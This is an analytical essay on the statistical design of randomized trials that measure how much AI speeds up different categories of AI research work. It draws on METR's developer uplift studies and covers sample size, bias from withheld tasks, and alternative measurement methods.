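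This value is inferred from a published interval, and the rounding of the interval alone leaves a range of about 0.60 to 0.63. Anyone planning a trial can check it directly by fitting the regression to the data METR has released and reading $s$ from the output. Reinhart (2025), *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, provides the data with exercises for statistics students and lists the forecasts, arm and completion time for each of the 246 tasks. The blog post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* also gives a standard error of 0.08, but it starts from the same published result, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

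METR's second trial suggests a larger spread. The standard error for all developers combined was about 0.058, from more than 800 tasks. If 800 tasks were split evenly between the arms, $s$ would be about 0.82. Part of that could reflect differences between developers, if METR's intervals allow for them. Completion times may also have become less predictable once developers were handing whole tasks to AI agents and working on something else meanwhile.

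Nobody seems to have measured $s$ for interpretability or evaluation tasks. An engineer fixing a data loader can usually estimate roughly how long it will take, but a researcher looking for the cause of a model's behaviour may find it in an hour or not at all, so it is prudent to plan for values of 0.9 and 1.2 as well. With $s = 1.2$, two thirds of tasks would take between 0.3 and 3.3 times as long as predicted.

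### What a trial of METR's size could find

With $s = 0.62$, a trial with 246 tasks can detect an overall time ratio of about 1.25, or its reciprocal, 0.80. If researchers divide the same tasks equally among three categories, each has 82, and the time ratios of two categories must differ by a factor of about 1.7 for the trial to detect the difference. With a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, that factor rises to 1.9.

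This table shows the chance that such a trial would find a given difference significant without a correction, and how many tasks per category would raise that chance to 80%:

| True category difference | Chance of detection with 82 tasks per category | Tasks per category for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8% | 2,660 |
| 1.25 | 21% | 485 |
| 1.5 | 55% | 147 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 70 |
| 2.0 | 95% | 50 |

A trial of this size would probably detect the invented category difference of 1.8 used so far, but would probably miss one of 1.25.

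A small trial that finds a significant difference will usually exaggerate it. With 82 tasks per category, an estimate has to be at least 1.46 to be significant. If the true difference is 1.25, the significant estimates in the right direction will average about 1.6. A company that took such an estimate at face value would plan for a gap more than twice the real one on the log scale.

These figures also assume equal numbers of tasks and correct labels. With the mix of 150 engineering, 60 evaluation and 30 interpretability tasks described earlier, the smallest detectable difference between engineering and interpretability is 2.0. If 15% of the tasks under each label belong to the other category, the smallest detectable difference rises from 1.7 to about 2.2.

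### Hours and pay

Tasks in the trial by Becker and colleagues took 2.0 hours on average, and developers earned $150 an hour. At that length and rate of pay, a trial that could detect a difference of 1.25 between any two of three categories would cost roughly this much in participants' time:

| $s$ | Detectable difference with 82 tasks per category | Tasks per category to detect 1.25 | Hours, three categories | Pay at $150 an hour |
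|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.7 | 485 | 2,910 | $437,000 |
| 0.82 | 2.0 | 850 | 5,100 | $765,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1,020 | 6,120 | $918,000 |
| 1.2 | 2.9 | 1,820 | 10,920 | $1.64 million |

Paying $50 an hour, as METR did in its second trial, would cut the cost to a third. But METR thinks the lower rate probably contributed to developers' unwillingness to work without AI, so paying less may make the result less reliable. Interpretability tasks may also take longer than two hours, and the researchers who can do them may cost more.

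Recruiting enough participants may be harder than paying them. Developers in the first trial completed about 15 tasks each, and at that rate even the cheapest row in the table requires about 95 participants. METR's second trial had 57. Researchers also need to list more tasks than they expect developers to finish. Developers in the first trial dropped or didn't finish about 13% of their assigned tasks, and at that rate a category needs about 560 listed tasks to end up with 485 completed ones.

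### Where the rules of thumb come from

Researchers often hear that detecting an interaction takes four or sixteen times as many observations as detecting an overall effect. The factor of sixteen comes from a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), which assumes two groups of equal size. With $N$ tasks in total, the standard error of the overall effect is $2s/\sqrt{N}$ and that of the difference between the groups is $4s/\sqrt{N}$. If the difference is as large as the overall effect, detecting it with the same power takes four times as many tasks. If it is half as large, the standard error must also be halved, which brings the total to sixteen times as many.

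Under those assumptions, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it does detect the interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times too large. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a later post on the same blog, explains the reasoning again and cites the textbook *Regression and Other Stories*, which also covers it.

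*Interaction analyses* (Baranger, 2019) gives a rule that looks different from the 2018 post's but agrees with it once the definitions are clear. It calls for four times the sample to detect an interaction half the size of the main effect, and sixteen times for one a quarter of the size. Suppose a treatment has an average effect of 0.6, with 0.45 in one group and 0.75 in the other. The 2018 post defines the interaction as the difference between the groups, 0.3, which is half the average effect. Baranger's figures match a regression that codes both treatment and group as −1 and 1, which gives coefficients of 0.3 for the treatment and 0.075 for the interaction, a quarter as large. Under both definitions, detecting this interaction takes sixteen times the sample needed to detect the average effect.

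The blog Data Colada starts instead from a study of one group that found an effect. Showing that the effect is 70% smaller in another group takes four times as many subjects in each cell (each combination of group and arm). There are also four cells instead of two, so a study of 100 subjects becomes one of 800. For example, a company might have tested AI assistance on engineering alone, found a time ratio of 0.5, and want to show that the ratio for interpretability is about 0.81, which is 30% of the effect on the log scale.

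None of these multipliers suits every trial of AI research, because the gap between categories can be small or large relative to the average effect. For example, time ratios of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same geometric mean, 0.67, as ratios of 0.6 and 0.75. With $s = 0.62$, detecting that average takes about 76 tasks. Detecting the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 takes about 140 tasks across the two categories, less than twice as many, while detecting the gap between 0.6 and 0.75 takes about 970, nearly thirteen times as many. Applying the formula directly to the smallest gap that matters is better than using a multiplier.

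### Researchers who work in only one category

The formula treats every task as independent, which is too optimistic if each person works in only one category and AI helps some people more than others. Suppose each category has $J$ people, and let $\sigma_u$ be the standard deviation of the log time ratio from one person to another. The standard error becomes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{8s^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_u^2}{J}}$$

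With $\sigma_u = 0.3$ and an average time ratio of 0.7, about two thirds of people would have ratios between 0.52 and 0.94. If each category has 8 people and 82 tasks, the detectable difference rises from 1.7 to about 2.0. The true figure is nearer 2.1, because a test based on 16 people has a higher threshold than 1.96.

Extra tasks shrink only the first term under the square root. If everyone benefited equally from AI, 485 tasks per category would be enough to detect a difference of 1.25. If the benefit varies from person to person, a trial with that many tasks but only 8 people per category could detect only a difference of 1.6 or more, and even unlimited tasks would lower that only to 1.5. Detecting a difference of 1.25 takes at least 29 people per category, however many tasks each person completes. If each person completes 15 tasks, the trial needs about 61 people per category, or 183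 in all.

The 0.3 is an assumption. METR's first trial is compatible with no variation between people in how much AI affects their speed, and also with quite a lot. AI appeared to slow down 75% of developers. An estimate for one developer based on 15 tasks has a standard error of about 0.32, so if AI had slowed every developer by the same 19%, about 29% of them would still have appeared faster with AI by chance.

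If 16 people instead share the 82 tasks in each of two categories, and the gap between a person's two log time ratios has a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, the detectable difference is only about 1.8.

Adding tasks does not reduce the variation between trials either. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that repeated trials might find results ranging from a 55% fall in completion time to a 193% increase, if AI's effect varied between them as much as effects vary between trials in medicine and economics. A single trial cannot show how much results would vary, so these figures depend heavily on the comparison with other fields. Comparing categories within one trial removes only the variation that affects them all equally, so it would not remove the effect of a new tool that helps only with training code.

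### What a null result permits

Suppose a trial with 82 tasks per category finds that AI speeds up engineering and interpretability equally, a ratio of 1.0. The 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 0.68 to 1.46, so AI could still be speeding up engineering almost one and a half times as much as interpretability, or the reverse.

Without AI, the company in the earlier example would need twelve months to reach the next limit on model strength and twelve to reach its interpretability milestone. If the time ratio for engineering is 0.5 and the category difference is 1.46, it reaches the limit after six months and the milestone after almost nine. The null result therefore does not rule out a wait of nearly three months between the two.

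To show that two speedups are similar, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be too small to matter, which is called the equivalence margin. A company that could accept a six-week delay might choose a margin of 1.25, since interpretability would then take 7.5 months instead of 6. The researchers test two hypotheses, that the true category difference is at least 1.25 and that it is at most 0.8. They claim equivalence only if they can reject both at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between 0.8 and 1.25. A 90% interval is enough because the true value can't lie beyond both margins, so at most one of the two rejections can be a mistake.

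The null result above fails this test, because its 90% interval runs from 0.73 to 1.37. Proving equivalence takes at least as many tasks as finding a difference of the same size. If the true ratios are equal and $s = 0.62$, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires these numbers:

| Equivalence margin | Tasks per category |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 530 |
| 1.5 | 160 |
| 2.0 | 55 |

With 82 tasks per category, the narrowest margin that gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about 1.8, so the trial could rule out only very large gaps. If the company only wants to know that interpretability isn't lagging, it can test the upper margin alone, and 380 tasks per category are then enough for a margin of 1.25. It has to choose that test before seeing the data.

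Many results will show neither a difference nor equivalence. For example, an estimated ratio of 1.2 from 82 tasks per category has a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.75, so the trial was too small to show either. With several thousand tasks, a ratio of 1.1 can be statistically significant and also within the equivalence margin.

### Getting more precision from the same tasks

Better forecasts are probably the easiest way to reduce the number of tasks a trial needs. The value of 0.62 for $s$ already accounts for developers' forecasts. If the forecasts' correlation of 0.59 with actual times also holds on the log scale, a trial without forecasts would need about 745 tasks per category instead of 485 to detect a difference of 1.25. If researchers could raise the correlation to 0.8, for example by averaging the forecasts of two people who know the project, about 270 tasks per category would be enough.

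Other facts recorded before assignment can help if they predict completion time. METR's dataset includes ratings of how familiar the developer was with that type of issue. According to Reinhart, METR began recording these ratings only halfway through the study, so an analyst who wants to use them has to drop the earlier tasks or guess their ratings. Adjusting for measures that predict little can increase the number of participants needed. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025) reanalyses an HIV trial whose original plan required 146 participants. Adjusting for patients' immune cell counts and treatment history cut the recalculated number to 100, but adjusting for treatment history alone raised it to 158.

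Giving the same fixed tasks to several people also removes differences in difficulty that the forecasts missed. If those differences account for half of the remaining variance, the trial needs half as many completed tasks. But AI may help with some tasks more than others, so using a small set of tasks creates the same problem as using a small group of people. If AI's effect varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3 and each category has 8 fixed tasks, the trial can't reliably detect a difference below 1.5 between the kinds of work those tasks represent, even with hundreds of participants.

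With fewer categories, each one gets more tasks. If 246 tasks cover only engineering and interpretability, the detectable difference is 1.56, compared with 1.7 for three categories, or 1.9 with the correction. To detect 1.25, a two-category trial would need 970 tasks and about $291,000 in pay at $150 an hour. The company would learn nothing about evaluation, but if its main concern is whether interpretability keeps up, I would expect a two-category trial to be the best use of a limited budget.

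Standard sample-size formulas assume that AI changes every log time by the same amount. Branson and colleagues show that when effects vary, a trial with more than a 50% chance of detecting the average effect needs fewer tasks than the formula suggests, provided the spread of times in each arm stays the same. They advise caution, because researchers rarely know how much effects will vary, and the variation may widen the spread of times. Their result also concerns the average effect on the tasks in the trial, so it doesn't help researchers generalise to other people or tasks.

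Since $s$ is so uncertain, a trial can also start with a guess and correct it halfway. Kanata and colleagues describe a way to do this without looking at which arm did better:

1. Before the trial, the researchers assume a spread of outcomes and an effect size, and calculate a sample size without any adjustment for forecasts or similar measures.
2. When, say, half of the outcomes are in, they pool both arms and measure how much variation remains after adjusting for those measures.
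3. They subtract a quarter of the squared assumed effect, because pooling two equal groups whose averages differ by $\delta$ adds $\delta^2/4$ to the variance.
4. They recalculate the sample size from the remaining variance, within a maximum fixed in advance.

The recalculation doesn't use the estimated effect, so it should not produce extra false positives, and simulations by Kanata and colleagues support this. Their method covers the overall effect in a two-arm trial. To compare categories, researchers would have to measure the pooled variation within each category and put it into the formula for the category difference. Suppose they planned 485 tasks per category, assuming $s = 0.62$ and a time ratio of 0.7, and found a pooled standard deviation of 0.9 halfway through. Subtracting the variance that the assumed time ratio would produce gives $s = 0.88$, so the trial needs about 980 tasks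 per category.

The subtraction matters much more if AI has a very large effect. Suppose the true time ratio is 0.2 and the true $s$ is 0.62. Pooling the arms then gives a variance of 1.03, of which 0.65 comes from the effect of AI. Researchers who had assumed a time ratio of 0.5 would subtract only 0.12 and conclude that they needed 1,150 tasks per category instead of 485. A statistician outside the team could avoid this error by analyzing the arms separately and reporting only the residual standard deviation. With hundreds of tasks, this barely raises the risk of a false positive, as long as the team doesn't learn the estimated effects before the trial ends.

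## Trials on developers' own tasks

METR's two trials of software developers used much of the design described so far. Neither trial compared different kinds of AI research, so they can't show whether AI speeds up engineering more than interpretability. They are still useful because the second trial lost participants and tasks in ways that, in a stratified trial, could hide a difference between categories or create a false one.

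### The early-2025 trial

The 16 developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. When the developers could use AI, most worked in the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models.

The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long they had actively spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer later requested. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their completion times by 24%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

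The result held up in several checks. Among the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the developers' own reports and 25% based on the length of the recordings. Because 27 tasks were never reviewed, METR filled in the missing review time with averages. When it instead assumed an hour of review in one arm and none in the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which arm got the hour.

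METR labelled the activities in 74 of the recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and being idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand.

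Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it didn't help.
- They already knew the code very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down.

The second, third and fifth depend on the setting, and Becker and colleagues say that AI could still speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The models have also improved so much since early 2025 that the ratio of 1.19 describes little beyond that period.

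Some of the trial's 246 tasks were close to machine-learning engineering, including at least 40 from machine-learning libraries such as GPT-NeoX, which is for training large language models. A trial with 40 tasks and the same residual spread could reliably detect only a time ratio above about 1.7 or below about 0.58, so analysing these tasks separately would reveal little. Maintaining a public library is also a narrower job than engineering at an AI company.

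### Which tasks AI slowed down most

AI slowed developers down more on familiar tasks, meaning those where they rated their own experience above 3 out of 5, and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. Their interview comments fit this pattern. A developer who had never used Git hooks, which run scripts automatically when someone saves changes to a project, thought that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that AI could never outdo the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised piece of code.

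The developers were wrong about AI's average effect but roughly right about which tasks it would help with most. Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by how much time the developer had expected AI to save. AI caused no slowdown in the group with expected savings of 33% or more. It slowed work in the middle group, and slowed it most in the group with the lowest expectations. TFD's reanalysis found weak evidence of a similar pattern in the second trial. If developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, they can also keep those tasks out of a trial.

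Results varied widely between developers, but chance could explain much of that, as the earlier calculation showed. Becker and colleagues also split the sample by prior experience with AI tools and found no clear difference. Developers who said they had experimented with AI, or had used it as much as possible, were slower with it than those who had used it normally.

Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for statistically significant comparisons among so many subgroups, and describe this analysis as speculative. Two of their checks show how unstable the estimates are. The slowdown was 42% among developers who finished all their no-AI tasks, but 21% among the slightly smaller group who finished all their tasks, with and without AI. Leaving out a few developers is unlikely to have revealed a real difference of that size, and a comparison between bug fixes and new features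 in the same data deserves the same caution.

### The late-2025 trial

For its second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 47 new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then many developers had moved from editor suggestions to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task after one instruction.

Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI and new ones took 4% less, but neither result is statistically significant on its own. The evidence for a change since the first trial is somewhat stronger. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19 in the first trial and 0.82 for the returning developers. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.69, with an interval from about 0.50 to 0.95 if the two estimates are independent. Better tools may explain the change, but only 10 of the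 original 16 developers came back, so the two groups also differ.

If large, mature projects were part of the reason for the slowdown in the first trial, AI should have helped the new developers more than the other group, since some of them worked on smaller and newer projects. The estimate instead suggests that AI helped them less, although the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The new developers' lists may also have left out the tasks on which AI helped most.

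METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that the new data suggest recent models cause material acceleration, while also calling the trial method unreliable. Both claims can be true, but then the case for a large speedup rests mainly on participants' own estimates, which METR acknowledges can be quite unreliable.

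### Missing developers and missing tasks

By late 2025, more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI, even though METR paid them for tasks they had chosen themselves. One developer from the first trial wanted to help update the results but felt torn about giving up AI, and another had already said they were unlikely to take part again for the same reason. The trial therefore lacked some of the people who expected the most from AI.

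The 30% to 50% of participants who withheld tasks would not have lost money by submitting them. At $50 an hour, METR would have paid about $1,000 for a task that takes 20 hours by hand and $100 if AI cut it to two hours. One developer didn't want to spend 18 extra hours on something a machine could do, and a higher hourly rate only partly makes up for that. Unfinished no-AI tasks also make AI look less useful if people drop the ones that are slowest by hand, as in the earlier example.

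Agents that run in the background make time harder to measure. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, works on something else for 50 minutes, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The hands-on time is 30 minutes and the elapsed time is 80 minutes, so the time ratio is 0.5 or 1.33 depending on which the developer reports. The agent can also slow down work in the no-AI arm. If the developer does a no-AI task during those 50 minutes and keeps stopping to check on the agent, AI looks more helpful than it is.

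Developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the arms, for example in how many tests they wrote. A task that takes the same time with AI but ends with better tests counts as no speedup.

METR considers refusals and withheld tasks the most serious problems. It expects its estimates to be lower bounds on AI's real effect, but adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias. The bias is indeed small unless developers withhold a large share of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose half of all tasks have a time ratio of 0.9 and the other half 0.4, for a geometric mean of 0.6. If 40% of developers each withhold a quarter of their tasks with a ratio of 0.4, the trial loses a tenth of those tasks and the measured ratio is 0.61.

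### What withheld tasks do to a category difference

A comparison between categories is safe from this bias if it affects both time ratios by the same factor. Take engineering and interpretability, and suppose that each consists of half high-gain and half low-gain tasks, as above. The true time ratio is then 0.6 in both categories, and the true category difference is 1. The measured values depend on what participants withhold:

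| High-gain tasks withheld | Engineering time ratio | Interpretability time ratio | Category difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Half in both categories | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Half in engineering only | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| All in engineering only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

In the third row, two thirds of the remaining engineering tasks have a ratio of 0.9 and one third have 0.4, so the geometric mean is $(0.9^2 \times 0.4)^{1/3} = 0.69$. AI appears to help interpretability more, although it helps both categories equally. In the last row, only low-gain engineering tasks remain, and AI seems to speed up interpretability one and a half times as much.

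Adding tasks reduces random error but not this bias. With a residual standard deviation of 0.62, the bias in the third row would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 11% with 82 tasks per category, and to about 40% with 485.

Even when participants withhold the same share of high-gain tasks in every category, the bias is not always equal. If a fraction $p$ of the tasks in a category are high-gain and participants withhold a fraction $w$ of those, the log time ratio rises by

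$$\frac{p(1-p)w}{1-pw}\,\log\frac{0.9}{0.4}$$

This depends on $p$, so it differs between categories with different mixes of high-gain and low-gain tasks. Suppose three quarters of engineering tasks but only one quarter of interpretability tasks are high-gain. The true time ratios are then 0.49 and 0.73, which differ by a factor of 1.5. If participants withhold half of the high-gain tasks in both categories, the measured factor is 1.45. If they withhold all of them, the measured ratio is 0.9 in both categories and the difference disappears.

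A more realistic worry is that participants withhold more tasks in the category where AI helps more. If they withhold 80% of the high-gain engineering tasks and none of the interpretability tasks, the engineering ratio rises from 0.49 to 0.66 and the category difference falls from 1.5 to 1.1. AI would then appear to speed up interpretability almost as much as engineering.

Nobody has measured whether researchers would withhold engineering tasks more often than interpretability tasks, but there is reason to expect that they would withhold some kinds of task more than others. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code for running models for users. All three count as engineering, so even within one category participants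 would probably be much more reluctant to submit some tasks to the trial than others. The mix of engineering tasks could therefore change during a trial even if nobody relabelled a task.

How people record time can also bias the comparison. If engineers in the agent example reported hands-on time and interpretability researchers reported elapsed time, the trial would show a difference of 2.7 between the categories for identical work. Interpretability researchers who often wait for experiments may be used to leaving out waiting time, but engineers might be too. Screen recordings can show whether people follow the instructions about which hours to count.

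Researchers can limit this problem by asking participants to list the tasks they withhold from randomization, with a category and a forecast for each. Suppose a quarter of the engineering tasks participants report are withheld, and the rest have a time ratio of 0.69. If AI would have cut the withheld tasks to 0.4 of their usual time, the ratio for all the tasks would be 0.60. It would be 0.50 if the withheld tasks had a ratio of 0.2, and 0.73 if they had a ratio of 0.9. Doing the same for interpretability gives a range for the difference between the categories. The range may be wide, but it shows how much the result depends on the withheld tasks. Some people will leave tasks off this list too, so the counts of withheld tasks are minimums.

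### Old tasks, new tasks and value

AI also changes which tasks people decide to do at all. METR distinguishes three measures of uplift, its word for how much AI increases productivity:

- **Uplift on old tasks:** how many times faster people could do, with AI, the work they would have done without it.
- **Uplift on new tasks:** how many times longer the work they choose now would take without AI.
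- **Uplift in value:** how many times more valuable their output is, allowing for the change in what they do.

In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours of an 8-hour day writing documents and four writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time per pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day equally, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old work, four of each, would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 33%. The new work would take 12 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 50%. If the value of the output is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.7, or 41%.

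The uplift in value lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. Uplift on old tasks is lower because it ignores the benefit of moving time towards work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks is higher because it is calculated as if people without AI would have done the same mix of work, which only makes sense with AI. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this ordering in *Formal Uplift* for someone who divides a fixed amount of time as well as possible, provided that doubling every kind of output doubles the value. The result comes from the theory of price indices, where economists have the same problem measuring living costs when shoppers switch to cheaper goods.

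People don't always divide their time well, because they act on how much they think AI helps. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI saved them time when it slowed them down. METR acknowledges that this and other complications, such as using AI now to learn it, could reverse the ordering.

Substitution between tasks can create a difference between categories even when AI has the same effect on each task in both. Suppose that engineering and interpretability both consist of coding tasks, which take 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, and thinking tasks, which take 1 hour either way. Before AI, people in both categories split an 8-hour day equally between coding and thinking. Engineers can easily swap coding for thinking, so with AI they keep splitting their time equally and produce much more code, as in METR's second, more extreme example. Interpretability researchers need one piece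 of code for every five hours of thinking, so they keep the old proportions and do more of both.

| Measure | Speedup in engineering | Speedup in interpretability | Category difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| Value | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| New tasks | 3.0 | 1.67 | 1.8 |

Each of the three category differences is the correct answer to a different question. A company that wants to know whether interpretability will keep up needs the category difference in value. A trial of completion times can't measure that difference directly, but it can put limits on it if it includes both old and new tasks. In this example, the category difference in value must be between 1.0 and 1.8, because the engineering uplift is between 1.67 and 3.0 and the interpretability uplift is the same on every measure.

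Researchers could take old tasks from a list of work that each team planned before it had capable agents, although some of those tasks will have lost their purpose. New tasks are those on people's current lists. METR's trials drew on current lists but were missing many of the tasks that people would only do with AI, so the estimates fall somewhere between the speedups on old and new tasks.

Uplift on new tasks overstates the gain in value most for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill mention that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app might once have taken months, so the time saved is enormous, but the author had built almost no apps before, which suggests they were never worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill show that there is no limit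 to how much uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value.

In AI research, an engineer might have an agent build a polished dashboard for a single experiment. The time ratio for that task could be 0.02, and a handful of such tasks would pull down the average for engineering. Participants are also likely to withhold these tasks, because they wouldn't want to do them by hand. METR treats its results as a lower bound on AI's effect on productivity, which is reasonable if the missing tasks were as valuable as the rest. If many were Cadillac tasks, a trial without them could estimate the uplift in value more accurately than a complete one. To measure how common such tasks are in each category, researchers could ask participants whether they would have done each task without AI, before telling them its arm.

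### METR's alternatives

In February 2026 METR listed six other ways of measuring AI's effect on productivity. Several have since produced results.

One alternative is the fixed-task experiment, and METR has since run a small one on AI research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

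Because everyone in this pilot had AI, nobody had a reason to refuse. But the result only compares two models and doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working alone. If the two effects multiply, the ratio between categories in Fable 5's total speedup is the ratio for Opus 4.6's speedup times the ratio for the further speedup from Fable 5. Fable 5 could therefore improve on Opus 4.6 equally in engineering and interpretability, while AI as a whole still helps engineering far more.

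The pilot also used a single engineering task that was easy to score by timing a script. METR needed that score to measure how long each group took to reach the same result. Interpretability tasks rarely have such a score, so researchers would need expert graders or problems with a known answer, such as finding a behaviour deliberately trained into a model.

When the organisers pick the tasks, their choices affect the measured difference between categories. If three quarters of their engineering tasks and one quarter of their interpretability tasks are of the kind that AI does well, they will find a difference of 1.5 even if the real mix is the same in both categories. A fairer method is to draw tasks at random from records of what each team worked on in a recent month. Someone would still have to rewrite them for outsiders, and the tasks that are hardest to rewrite may be the ones where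 AI helps least.

Randomizing people instead of tasks, another item on METR's list, avoids the problem of missing tasks, but some people may refuse to join, which biases the result by the same arithmetic. Suppose half of all engineers have a time ratio of 0.4 and half 0.9. If half of those who benefit most refuse to join, the measured ratio is 0.69 instead of 0.6. If interpretability researchers depend less on AI, they may refuse less often, which would again bias the comparison between them and engineers. The organizers can at least count refusals by category and ask those who decline how much they use AI, which is easier than finding out about tasks that nobody submitted.

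The shorter, more intensive experiments that METR has suggested might lose fewer participants, because someone who would refuse to give up AI for three months might accept two days without it. This is probably the most practical change for engineering, where many tasks take a few hours. It suits interpretability less well, because it may take weeks to find out whether an idea works, and a two-day trial would cover only the parts of a project that fit into two days.

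Researchers could also lower the chance that a task is assigned to the no-AI arm, an option that isn't on METR's list. If a task would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, its expected time is 11 hours with even odds but 5.6 hours with a 20% chance of the no-AI arm, so more people might submit it. The estimate would be less precise, since an 80–20 split gives a variance about 56% higher than an even one. Tasks with these odds need separate strata, because otherwise the AI arm would contain a larger share of high-gain tasks than the no-AI arm.

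Observational data avoid refusals because people work as usual. METR mentions transcripts of sessions with AI agents and public records, such as the roughly 4% of GitHub commits (saved changes to code) that Claude Code had written. Its largest effort of this kind is the inspection at Anthropic, which ran from August to October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, with great uncertainty.

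A company could label the same kinds of records as interpretability, evaluation or engineering and track each category over time. But without random assignment, it couldn't separate AI's effect from that of new staff, more computing power or a change in priorities, which affect categories differently. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026 because of new hires and researchers who moved from other areas. An analyst who saw only the safety teams' rising output could easily mistake it for a large AI speedup.

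Questionnaires are easy to run, and METR thinks that careful questions combined with time-use studies could still be informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model recently estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. These numbers measure different things, since one person's extra output does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR still considered the poll answers very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. Comparing categories of research would also require the answers to be equally inflated in each.

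Evaluations test AI agents without people, so nobody can refuse or withhold anything. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's recent results from such tests. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. An agent's score doesn't translate directly into a time ratio. An agent that fails 60% of tasks could still save a researcher a lot of time if failures are easy to spot, or none if someone has to check every line.

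The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR measured it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. The six models it tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR calls its estimate for people very uncertain because it came from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

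A horizon like this for each category would show where agents can replace paid work, but not how much faster people work with agents. Like the fixed-task pilot, it also needs a score that everyone accepts. Both of METR's examples are engineering tasks, where running time is an obvious score. Without comparable scores for interpretability, these methods will keep producing evidence only about engineering.

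## Trials that assign tasks of several kinds

METR's fixed-task pilot covered one engineering task, but organisers can use the same approach for several kinds of work. They write or choose the tasks and assign them, so participants can't hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. Each category also gets as many tasks as the design requires. People in both arms can work on the same tasks, and organisers can decide beforehand how to score them.

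A drawback of assigning tasks is that they look less like real work. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity, each expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between working with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The average was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Laboratory experiments averaged 0.73, studies in companies 0.19 and studies of open-source projects 0.01, and the last two did not differ significantly from zero. Laboratory tasks tend to be shorter and better structured, which may explain the gap. The choice of outcome may also explain it, since nine of the studies timed tasks while four counted commits.

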